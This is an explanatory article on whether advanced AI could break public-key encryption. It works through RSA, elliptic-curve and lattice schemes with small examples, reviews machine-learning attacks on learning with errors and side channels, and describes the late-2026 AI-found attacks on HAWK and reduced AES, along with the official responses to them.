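# Could Advanced AI Break Public-Key Encryption, and Would That Start an Arms Race?

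## How public-key encryption works and what counts as breaking it

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met communicate privately over a network that anyone can listen to. Each participant publishes one key, which locks messages, and keeps private a matching key that unlocks them. The method protects web browsing, messaging apps and online banking. Digital signatures, which are closely related, prove who issued a message or a software update. Both depend on a few mathematical problems being hard to solve, which mathematicians believe but have never proven. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Such a system might also find a shortcut for solving the problems that encryption depends on, and states and companies might then race to get it first and keep it secret.

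As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a practical break of RSA-2048, the most familiar public-key method, or of the newer standards meant to replace it. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, Geller (2026) reported on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. According to the timeline in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards on 30 November. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to those same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The agency spoke of a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, but a joint statement it issued that day with two other US bodies denied any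 "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the methods, but said that the newer standards do not share these weaknesses and that the lattice attack announced on 30 November is separate.

### RSA with small numbers

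Until the 1970s, almost all encryption was symmetric, meaning that sender and receiver used the same secret key and had to agree on it beforehand. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, the first practical public-key method open to the public, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard.

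To make a pair of keys, the owner picks two primes, say p = 61 and q = 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The owner also computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120 and chooses a number e that shares no factor with 3120, here e = 17. The owner then finds a number d for which e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3120, here d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The owner publishes n and e and keeps everything else secret.

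A message has to be a number smaller than n. Suppose it is 65. The sender computes 65^17 mod 3233, where "mod 3233" means the remainder after division by 3233. The sender can avoid writing out the 31-digit number 65^17 by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time. 65^2 gives 992, 65^4 gives 1232, 65^8 gives 1547 and 65^16 gives 789. Multiplying by 65 once more gives 2790, which is the encrypted message. The owner computes 2790^2753 mod 3233 in the same way and gets 65 back.

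Decryption works because of a theorem of Euler's: if a number m shares no factor with 3233, then m^3120 leaves remainder 1. Encrypting and then decrypting raises m to the power 15 × 3120 + 1. Fifteen blocks of 3120 contribute a factor of 1 each, and a single m is left over. (The few values of m that do share a factor with n also come back correctly, by a slightly different argument.)

An eavesdropper knows 3233, 17 and 2790. To find the private key she also needs 3120, which she gets by factoring n = 3233. She can factor a number this small by trying the primes in order, and the sixteenth, 53, divides it exactly. The other factor is 61, and 60 × 52 = 3120. She then applies Euclid's algorithm to 3120 and 17, which gives 3120 = 183 × 17 + 9, then 17 = 9 + 8, then 9 = 8 + 1. Working backwards through those lines gives 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17. Modulo 3120, −367 is the same as 2753, which is the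 private key. With it she can read whatever the owner can read and, if the owner also signs with this key, forge the signatures.

In RSA-2048, the number n has 617 decimal digits. Much better factoring methods than trial division exist, but none publicly known can factor numbers close to that size in practice. Real systems also mix random padding into each message, since an eavesdropper could otherwise encrypt her guesses with the public key and compare the results with the encrypted message. Nobody has proven that an attacker needs to factor n, so there may be another way to recover the original message.

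### Elliptic curves and lattices

The other long-established family of methods uses elliptic curves. An elliptic curve here is the set of solutions to an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime, say 17. A geometric rule for "adding" two points on the curve always gives another point on it, so one can start from G = (5, 1) and compute 2G = (6, 3), 3G = (10, 6) and so on, until the sequence repeats after 19 steps. Alice picks the secret number 3 and publishes 3G = (10, 6). Bob picks 5 and publishes 5G = (9, 16). Each multiplies the other's point by their own secret number, and both get 15G = (3, 16), from which they derive a shared key. A listener who sees the published points has to work out how many steps lead from G to one of them, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. In this small example, she can count the steps one by one. On the curves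 in common use, which have about 2^256 points, Alice can still compute her point in a few hundred additions by repeated doubling, but the best publicly known attack on a well-chosen curve takes about 2^128 additions.

In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer solve both factoring and the discrete logarithm problem quickly, and so break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has yet built such a computer. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that cryptographers designed post-quantum methods, which run on ordinary computers, because of this threat.

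The main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The US standards institute NIST issued both in 2024. They draw on a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker knows A and b and must find s, given that b = As + e mod q. Here A is a table of random numbers, s is a secret list, and e is a list of small random errors. Take q = 17 and s = (3, 5), and let the rows of A be (2, 7), (5, 3), (9, 12) and (1, 4). The first row gives 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17, and adding an error of 1 makes it 8. With errors of 1, −1, 1 and 0, the whole list is b = (8, 12, 3, 6). Without the errors, anyone could recover s from two rows by school algebra. With the errors, solving the first two rows gives (5, 7), which is off by 7 in the third row. If each error is known to be −1, 0 or 1, an attacker can still try all nine combinations for those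 two rows, and only (3, 5) fits all four rows. The smallest version of ML-KEM hides 512 numbers instead of two, which leaves far too many combinations to try.

The errors are small enough that the owner of s can still recover the message. To send one bit, a sender adds up some of the rows, say the first and the last, which gives (3, 11) on the left and 8 + 6 = 14 on the right. For a bit of 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, to the right side and gets 22, or 5 modulo 17. The owner computes 3 × 3 + 11 × 5 = 64, or 13 modulo 17, and subtracts it from 5. The result is 9 modulo 17, which is close to half of 17, so the bit was 1. A bit of 0 would have left 1, which is close to zero. Finding s amounts to finding the point nearest to b in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry keeps the keys small.

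### Why a web connection needs both kinds

Most everyday encryption is symmetric, meaning that the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles the data. The main standard, AES, scrambles data in repeated rounds using a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES is far faster than any public-key method, but it offers no way to share the key between parties that have never been in contact, such as a browser and an online shop.

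A secure web connection therefore uses public-key methods only at the start. AI Frontiers explains that the website sends its public key, which the browser uses to check messages the site has signed and to set up a shared secret key. The shared key then encrypts the rest of the session. The public-key step lasts a fraction of a second, but an eavesdropper who records the session and can later solve the underlying problem can recover the shared key and read everything without breaking AES. Storing encrypted traffic until an attack becomes available is known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

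A forger has to produce a false signature while somebody will still trust it, so a future attack on signatures, unlike one on encryption, does not expose old traffic. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives this difference as the reason ML-KEM already works in most browsers, Signal and iMessage, while the new signature standards have spread more slowly.

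### Measuring the cost of an attack

Cryptographers state the strength of a method as a security level, which is the number of operations the best known attack needs, written as a power of two. A level of 128 bits means about 2^128 operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers that each made a billion attempts per second would need about eleven trillion years. Each bit lost halves the work. A fall from 128 to 120 bits hardly matters, but a fall to 64 would put the method within reach of a well-funded attacker. NIST rates RSA-2048 at about 112 bits, and both RSA-3072 and the 256-bit elliptic curves at about 128. These ratings apply to attacks by ordinary computers. Quantum computers would also weaken AES-128, but Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) conclude in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* that it would remain secure with a shorter effective key length. Grover's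 algorithm, the relevant quantum attack, searches 2^128 keys in roughly 2^64 steps, but those steps are hard to divide among many machines.

A security level applies to a single key size, while running time describes how the number of operations in an attack grows as keys get longer. An attack takes polynomial time if that number grows like a fixed power of the key size n, such as n^3. It takes exponential time if each added bit multiplies the number by a constant factor, as with 2^n. Subexponential time lies between the two and includes quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. The following table gives the number of operations for one formula of each type.

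| Size n | Polynomial, n^3 | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log2 n) | Subexponential, 2^√n | Exponential, 2^n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^16 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^32 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^60 | 2^400 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,048,576 |

Longer keys protect well against an exponential attack, because doubling the key length squares the attacker's work but multiplies honest users' work by perhaps eight. They barely help against a polynomial attack, because the attacker's work grows at much the same rate as the users'. The best known factoring method is subexponential, which is why RSA needs keys of thousands of bits while elliptic curves need only 256. The table also shows that an attack whose work grows faster can still take less work at small sizes. The quasi-polynomial attack takes less work than the 2^√n attack only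 when n exceeds 65,536, and at n = 256 it takes 2^48 times as much.

Nobody has proven that any of the problems in use is hard. A proof that factoring, the discrete logarithm or learning with errors takes more than polynomial time would also settle P versus NP, the question whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which has been open for 55 years. Learning with errors has a partial guarantee, because Oded Regev proved in 2005 that anyone who can solve random instances of it could also, with a quantum computer, solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. But the difficulty of those hardest instances is also an assumption. The evidence for all of these assumptions is a record of failed attacks, and conjectures with a good record are sometimes refuted. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography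 Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 independent cryptographers, mentions in a note slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. Those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time.

### Five events that the press calls a break

News reports use "broken" for at least five kinds of event, and the people who have to respond differ from one to the next.

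A bug in one program can do great damage without breaking the mathematics behind the encryption. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, was an error in OpenSSL, a software library that a large share of web servers used. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including private keys. Maintainers had to fix the code, and server operators had to install the fix and replace any keys that might have leaked.

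A device can reveal its key even when the encryption method and the program are both correct. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a device takes to do private-key calculations can reveal the key, and he and others later showed that its power consumption can too. To prevent this, chip makers and the programmers of cryptographic libraries have to make time and power consumption independent of the key. If a vulnerable smart card cannot be updated, its owner has to replace it.

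An encryption scheme's security level falls when somebody finds an attack that needs less computation, but the attack may still need far more than anyone can carry out. A recent example is McEliece, a scheme nearly 50 years old that uses error-correcting codes. AI Frontiers reports that researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on it in August 2026, and that their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find the key below NIST's thresholds. Those thresholds start at the computation needed to search for an AES-128 key, so a scheme can fall below one and still be impossible to break in practice. Designers and standards bodies have to decide whether to lengthen the keys or drop the scheme. Users don't need to act before that decision unless the security level has fallen a lot.

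An asymptotic attack outperforms older attacks when keys are very long, but may be useless at the key sizes in use. Anthropic's lattice algorithm of November 2026 is of this type. CIRG found that against ML-KEM and ML-DSA it requires vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even for the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. CIRG expects improvements soon, but researchers still have to find out whether they could reduce that number enough to matter. CIRG advised organisations adopting the standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Ryan recommends that those already using them do nothing for now, arguing that a hurried change of keys or methods is riskier than the attack.

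A practical break recovers keys or forges signatures at the key sizes in use, on computers that exist. In 2022, an attack broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had passed NIST's early rounds, in an hour on a standard PC. SIKE had not become a standard, so few people had to act. If RSA-2048 were broken this way, nearly everyone would have to act, including browser makers, banks, device manufacturers and governments. Chris Peikert, a University of Michigan professor and CIRG member, told Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that an attack that ran on existing clusters or supercomputers would be "very, very serious". Hardly anyone but a state or a large company could carry out an attack of that size. Replacing the encryption, however quickly, would not protect traffic that an adversary had already recorded.

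The undisclosed weaknesses of 5 December are hard to place on this list. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were in the underlying mathematics, which rules out a bug or a leaking device. Both companies also denied an immediate threat, which makes a practical break less likely. A lower security level or an asymptotic attack seems more likely, though a company that had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" might word its statement cautiously even if the break were practical.

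Outsiders have looked for clues in the guidance that the NSA published on 2 December. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read it as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used curve of that size, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. This does not confirm a break, since both companies could have acted out of caution. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods without calling any of them broken or weakened, and that none of these had been approved for US national security systems. The NSA also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. Longer keys would be poor protection against a polynomial-time attack on factoring,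 so the advice suggests that the agency does not know of one. This is a weak hint, because 3,072 bits was already the NSA's minimum for RSA under its older rules.

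## Neural networks trained to recover keys

Long before AI systems did mathematical research, people tried to train neural networks to break encryption from examples. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions. During training, a computer gives the network an input, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many steps, the network may give good answers for inputs it has never seen. Anyone can generate RSA key pairs, so an attacker has unlimited examples that a network might use to learn to work out private keys from public ones.

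In *Can AI Break RSA Encryption?*, a programmer trained a neural network to produce private keys from public ones. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained on 50,000 pairs of SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its error fell from 7.66 to 4.58 in the first quarter of training and then hardly changed. Given new public keys, the network got the first 80 or so characters of the private key file right, which are the same in every such file, but got the key itself wrong. The programmer concluded that a larger network would probably fail too. The experiment was too small to show that, but there is a more general reason to expect it.

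### Why a nearly correct key doesn't help

Training depends on slightly better guesses producing slightly smaller errors. In the small RSA example with n = 3233, the private key 2753 turns the encrypted message 2790 back into 65. The key 2754 turns it into 302, and 2755 turns it into 2000. An attacker couldn't tell from either result that the key was almost right. Designers of symmetric ciphers such as AES aim for the same effect, in which changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output in no predictable pattern. The error is then about the same for every wrong key, so training can't use it to get closer to the correct one.

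Learning with errors, the problem behind ML-KEM, behaves in the same way if the attacker guesses whole secrets. Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, used this to check their guesses by subtracting the values computed from a guessed secret from the published values b. With the correct secret, only the small random errors remain, which had a standard deviation of 3 in their experiments. If even one entry of the secret is wrong, the differences spread evenly over all 251 possible values, with a standard deviation of about 72.

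### Meta's SALSA attacks

SALSA, developed by researchers at Meta and two universities, gets around this difficulty by training a network to imitate the calculation that uses the secret. The attacker collects many samples that share one secret, each consisting of a row of numbers a and the noisy result b. The attacker then trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict b from a. The network never receives the secret, but it can predict b better than chance only if its adjustable numbers have come to reflect part of the secret.

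To recover the secret, the attacker adds a random amount to one number in a row and asks the network for a new prediction. The predicted b should stay the same if the secret has a 0 in that position and change if it has a 1. She repeats this over many rows for every position, then uses the remainders to check the resulting guess. The network doesn't need to be accurate for this to work. *SALSA VERDE* (2023), which describes a later version, reports that the secret can be recovered as soon as the training error starts to fall.

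The method worked because the secrets were sparse, with almost all zeros and a few ones. This makes b the sum of a few numbers from the row, plus a small error, reduced modulo q. If the sum stays below q, the reduction doesn't change it, and finding which numbers went into it is easy. When the secret has three ones, the sum of three random numbers stays below q about one time in six. With ten ones, this happens about once in 3.6 million samples. Wenger and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting the rows to smaller numbers, so that the sums wrapped around q less often. For secrets with 50 entries, the share of ones that the method could handle rose from 8% to 30%.

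The first version recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, of which three were ones. Recovering the largest took 46 hours and about five million samples. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, so an ordinary computer could have tried them all. An attacker also wouldn't get millions of samples in practice. The researchers count 768 samples available from the smallest version of Kyber, the design that NIST standardised as ML-KEM.

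Picante, the second version, needed far fewer samples. Li, Sotakova and colleagues started with four samples per entry of the secret, combined random subsets of them, and applied lattice reduction, a standard technique for finding combinations in which the numbers are small. This produced millions of new training samples with the same secret. Small numbers wrap around q less often, so the network could handle secrets with many more ones, though the noise also grew. Picante recovered secrets with 350 entries, 60 of which were ones. According to *NoMod* (2025), Picante could also recover some of the secret directly from the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each input position influences the output. Li and colleagues wrote that Picante did not threaten the standards NIST had proposed.

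Lattice reduction shrinks most columns of the data but leaves some at full size. Researchers call the full-size columns "cruel" and the others "cool". Earlier versions of SALSA failed whenever the secret had more than three nonzero entries in the cruel columns, where the sums still wrap around often. In April 2026, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues raised this limit to eight in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. They trained the network on up to 400 million samples, repeated samples as many as 50 times, and recovered the cool entries by eliminating the most likely zeros one at a time. Using larger networks did not improve the attack, but repeating samples did. In a test on one secret, doubling the total amount of training cut the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 1.6 without repetition and 3.9 with 50 repeats.

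Exhaustive search could not feasibly have found these secrets. Finding 14 ones among 256 entries would take about 10^22 attempts, and finding 75 among 512 would take about 10^91. But the settings were much easier than those of ML-KEM, as the following table shows. A larger q makes the problem easier because the errors are smaller relative to q.

| Attack or standard | Entries in the secret | Size of q | Nonzero entries |
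| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALSA, 2022 | 128 | 8 bits | 3 |
| Picante, 2023 | 350 | 32 bits | 60 |
| Verde, 2023 | 512 | 41 bits | 63 |
| April 2026 version | 512 | 41 bits | 70 (75 with simulated samples) |
| April 2026 version | 256 | 12 bits | 14 |
| Smallest ML-KEM | 512 | 12 bits | about 350 |

The figure of 75 comes from samples that the researchers simulated to save computing time. A real attacker couldn't do this, since she would need the secret to calculate b. On samples produced by actual lattice reduction, the best result in that setting was 70. The two kinds of data gave similar results in other settings, so the lower figure may only reflect the smaller number of real samples. Producing real samples takes a lot of computing time. Alfarano and colleagues spent about 42 million processor hours on lattice reduction for the whole project.

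ML-KEM draws each entry of its secret from a small range around zero, and in the smallest version about two thirds of the entries are nonzero. None of these attacks has recovered a secret with close to that share of nonzero entries. The attacks matter more for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, because some designs use sparse secrets for speed.

### Comparison with older lattice attacks

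Even on sparse secrets, the networks have not clearly beaten attacks that use no machine learning. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on problems with the same dimension and q as the smallest ML-KEM but with artificially sparse secrets. SALSA recovered one of ten secrets with nine nonzero entries in 36 hours, using more than 3,000 processors and then 256 graphics chips. Cool & Cruel, which tries every possibility for the cruel columns and calculates the rest, recovered a secret with eleven nonzero entries in 28 hours, using a twentieth as many processors. The standard lattice attack, which looks for an unusually short vector that encodes the secret, had found nothing after 1,100 hours.

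Other cryptographers thought Meta's researchers had set up the older attacks badly. In *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art* (August 2023), Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková solved two of Verde's own test cases with 270 and 990 times less computing time, using fewer than 100 lines of code. Sotáková had helped develop Picante.

Postlethwaite also worked on a fuller comparison, *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. The paper shows that Cool & Cruel is a form of an attack published in 2017, and that the benchmark left out a well-known shortcut for sparse secrets. Since most entries in the secret are zero, an attacker can guess a set of positions that are all zero, drop them, and solve a much smaller problem, trying another set if the guess is wrong. A related method,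 which allows a few nonzero entries among the dropped positions, solved the benchmark's case with eleven nonzero entries within six hours in five out of six attempts, on a single server with one graphics chip. Cool & Cruel had succeeded in two out of ten attempts, using 256 graphics chips.

The comparison with SALSA is indirect, because Karenin and colleagues tested their attacks against Cool & Cruel, which had beaten SALSA in the earlier benchmark. Alfarano and colleagues' claim that their 2026 version outperforms methods without machine learning remains unproven. They compare it with Cool & Cruel, not the faster attacks that had been public since May 2025, and on one of their two hardest settings it only matches Cool & Cruel.

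Karenin and colleagues also suggest that SALSA's network, which trains on the same reduced samples that Cool & Cruel uses, learns a statistical test for telling such samples from random numbers. Cryptographers already had tests of this kind. If this explanation is right, lattice reduction exposes the pattern, and the network is one of several ways to detect it.

### Learning from power use and timing

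Machine learning has been much more successful at extracting keys from devices that leak information. A simple program for RSA signatures goes through the private key bit by bit, squaring a number at every step and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) explains that somebody who measures a smart card's power use during this calculation can read the key off the graph by eye. Programmers can make the card multiply at every step, which also removes the difference in timing. Small variations in power remain, because a chip uses more power when more of its switches change state. Another defence, masking, splits each secret value into random shares and does most of the calculation on the shares separately.

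To attack such a device, an attacker obtains a similar one and records its power use while it works with keys she knows. She trains a network to predict parts of the key from these recordings, then applies it to recordings of the target. Each moment of a recording depends on only a small part of the key, so a network that gets some parts right makes a smaller error than one that gets none right. Training can therefore improve the network gradually.

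Researchers have used machine learning to recover keys since about 2010, and deep networks since 2016. Mothukuri and Parizi cite an attack that recovered a 128-bit AES key from one power recording of a protected device. They say older statistical methods need millions of recordings. They also cite an attack that recovered a key from electromagnetic signals 25 metres away, though only under laboratory conditions. The attacker still has to get close enough to measure the target, and Cloudflare says finding a network that works can take weeks on powerful computers.

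In 2023, Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner published an attack of this type on a masked implementation of Kyber. One news outlet reported it under the headline "AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm". Cloudflare, which had already deployed Kyber, replied that the algorithm was not broken and faulted the reporting rather than the research. The attack needed power measurements from a device running the implementation, so it could not help someone who had only recorded encrypted internet traffic.

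### Bugs in cryptographic libraries

AI also helps people find programming errors in encryption libraries. In November 2024, Google reported that test programs written with the help of a language model had uncovered a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The programs feed a library large numbers of malformed inputs and check whether it crashes. Certain unusual descriptions of an elliptic curve could make OpenSSL read or write outside the memory set aside for it, but the flaw did not make the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves any easier to solve. OpenSSL's maintainers rated it as low severity and corrected the code.

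Other bugs, such as Heartbleed, have been far more serious, but they too affected only the programs that contained them. Searching for bugs gives clear feedback because a crash shows the tester where to look.

### Does AI only find patterns?

Many people have concluded from results like these that AI cannot break encryption itself. In *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, a consultant who helps companies prepare for quantum computers argues that AI is good at finding patterns, but designers of modern ciphers have removed the patterns, so the output looks like noise to anyone without the key. He adds that AI runs on ordinary computers, which have no known fast method for factoring or the other problems behind public-key encryption. AI can therefore help attackers exploit bugs and devices that leak information, he concludes, but it cannot break the underlying mathematics.

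The first step is largely right about networks trained on encrypted data or on key pairs. SALSA is a partial exception because it recovers secrets from samples alone. However, it works only when the secret is sparse and leaves a pattern that ML-KEM's secrets don't. Older ciphers have had such flaws too. Attackers broke RC4, once widely used, by exploiting statistical biases in its output.

The step about ordinary computers is weaker. It applies equally to human mathematicians, who broke SIKE even though nobody had known a fast method for that problem either. The consultant overstates the breakthrough needed when he compares it to a proof that P = NP. A fast factoring method would not prove P = NP, because nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP. He also concedes that a mathematical discovery could overturn the assumptions behind encryption and that an AI might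 help to find one, which undermines most of the claim that AI can't break encryption. Finally, he points out that no standards body had responded to AI as it had to quantum computers. That was a reasonable sign of what experts believed, but it has been weaker evidence since the NSA cited disclosures from AI companies in its call of 2 December 2026.

In March 2026, Mothukuri and Parizi made a more technical version of the objection. They cite CipherBank, a test in which 18 language models tried to solve 2,358 decryption problems. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45% and mostly failed on more complicated historical ciphers. None of the models solved any problem that used properly implemented modern encryption. Mothukuri and Parizi attribute these failures to the design of the networks. They cite research showing that language models do arithmetic with memorised rules of thumb, and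 a proof that transformers cannot reliably chain functions together over large domains. They argue that more data or larger models would not remove these limits.

These findings concern what a network can calculate internally, and they are little evidence of whether it can do research. Peter Shor could not have factored a 600-digit number in his head, but he devised an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do it. A language model can likewise propose an idea, write a program to test it and revise the idea when the test fails. The program does the calculation, so the model's own poor arithmetic matters much less. The models tested in CipherBank were also old by the time the review appeared. Later in 2026, newer models found attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on shortened versions of AES.

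Research of this kind also provides the feedback that a network lacks when it trains on encrypted data. A researcher might break a version of AES-128 with fewer than the full ten rounds, or find an attack that takes somewhat less work than an older one. Neither result reveals a real user's key, but both give researchers something to improve on.

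## The AI-found attacks on HAWK and on reduced AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two attacks. One was a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard, and the other was a somewhat faster attack on a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven. Neither threatened a system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack needs far more data than anyone could collect.

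In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK among the nine remaining schemes. It was the only one based on lattices, and its attractions were small keys and fast signing.

### A hidden square grid

HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker knows that two lattices are identical except for a rotation and has to find that rotation. In HAWK, one lattice is the square grid of points whose coordinates are all whole numbers, and the other is a rotated copy. The attacker has to find which way the grid's axes run in the copy.

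In two dimensions, the owner might choose the secret vectors (2, 1) and (5, 3), which can be added and subtracted to reach every point of the grid. The owner publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and their inner product, 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13. These three numbers determine the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them, but not how the vectors lie on the grid. To find the axes, the attacker looks for combinations of the two vectors that have length 1. If she takes x copies of the first and y copies of the second, she must solve 5x² + 26xy + 34y² = 1 in whole numbers. Two solutions are x = 3, y = −1 (since 45 − 78 + 34 = 1) and x = −5, y = 2. From these she can calculate a key that signs as well as the owner's.

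She can find them by trial here, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, hides a 1,024-dimensional grid. The work needed by the best known methods grows exponentially with the dimension.

### How a symmetry halves the search

An automorphism of a lattice is a symmetry, meaning a rotation or reflection that carries the lattice onto itself. For example, if you flip the square grid across its horizontal axis, (2, 1) goes to (2, −1), and every grid point lands on a grid point. The attacker knows that the hidden grid has this symmetry, but to use it she has to express it in terms of the published vectors, and she can't do that without knowing where the axis is. Everyone knows a few of the symmetries from HAWK's design. Cryptographers call these automorphisms trivial and all others nontrivial.

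Suppose somebody tells her how the flip acts in the example. It turns the first vector into 11 times the first minus 4 times the second, and the second into 30 times the first minus 11 times the second. The flip doesn't move points on the horizontal axis, so she looks for x and y that it doesn't change. This gives 11x + 30y = x, or x = −3y, so she only has to search a line instead of a plane. The shortest solution is x = 3 and y = −1, which is one of the two she needed.

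In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that this also works for the real scheme. The points that a suitable symmetry leaves in place form a lattice with at most half as many dimensions, and its short vectors lead to the key. The work grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent, for example from 2^100 operations to about 2^50. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. He and van Gent knew of no such symmetry that an attacker could compute.

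Mythos found a symmetry in the structure that keeps HAWK's keys small. The secret key is a two-by-two table, B, whose entries are polynomials in a symbol ζ for which ζ^n = −1. Each polynomial has n coefficients, where n is the number in the scheme's name, such as 512 in HAWK-512. Replacing ζ with −ζ reverses the sign of every second coefficient. Earlier attacks of this type had replaced ζ only with 1/ζ. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) compares B with the table that results from the sign changes. A third table, V, converts one into the other and gives the attacker the symmetry.

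Nobody can calculate V directly without B, but V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the hidden grid, and V is one of the lattice's n + 2 shortest vectors. The attacker finds those vectors and identifies V and its negative by checking which entries are odd. She then computes the points that the symmetry leaves in place, which form a square grid with n dimensions, and finds that grid's shortest vectors to get the key.

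For both searches, the attacker can use an algorithm that Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, published in 2023. It breaks a search in a square grid into many searches for a shortest vector in about half as many dimensions. For HAWK-512, the smaller searches are in 257 dimensions, while the attack that the designers used for their security estimate needed 452.

| Version | Earlier cost of recovering a key | Cost with the new attack |
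| --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's announcement and isn't directly comparable with the other two, which count elementary logic operations. For HAWK-256, Straznickas and Weis give 2^62 and 2^38 for a single search under one counting method, and 2^74 and 2^52 under another. Their figures for the larger versions are upper limits. Under the designers' rules of thumb, the figures would be about 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024.

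HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a target for cryptanalysts, not for use. Anthropic's program recovered private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program produces a key equivalent to the owner's, but doesn't recover the random seed from which the owner made the key. It then signs a message with the equivalent key and checks the signature with HAWK's reference software. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512.

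### Sixty hours of work by agents

Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together in an isolated environment, where they reviewed published papers, exchanged messages and tested ideas with mathematical software. Two of them investigated the central idea. The first dismissed it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, and after further messages both agreed that they had an attack. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

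The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, the operator mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Straznickas and Weis write that most of the mathematical discoveries were "AI-assisted" and that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. This is a slightly weaker claim than Anthropic's, which is that the model worked mostly autonomously.

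### HAWK's withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process on 29 July, the day after the announcement. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives the same date for the withdrawal.

An attack that takes 2^108 operations is still impossible in practice, and the designers could have restored the lost security by doubling HAWK's parameters. But HAWK's main advantage was its small size. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), a HAWK-512 public key takes up 1,024 bytes and a signature 555, while HAWK-1024 needs 2,440 and 1,221. The Hacker News reported that the designers said doubling the parameters, or moving to a more complex type of lattice, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

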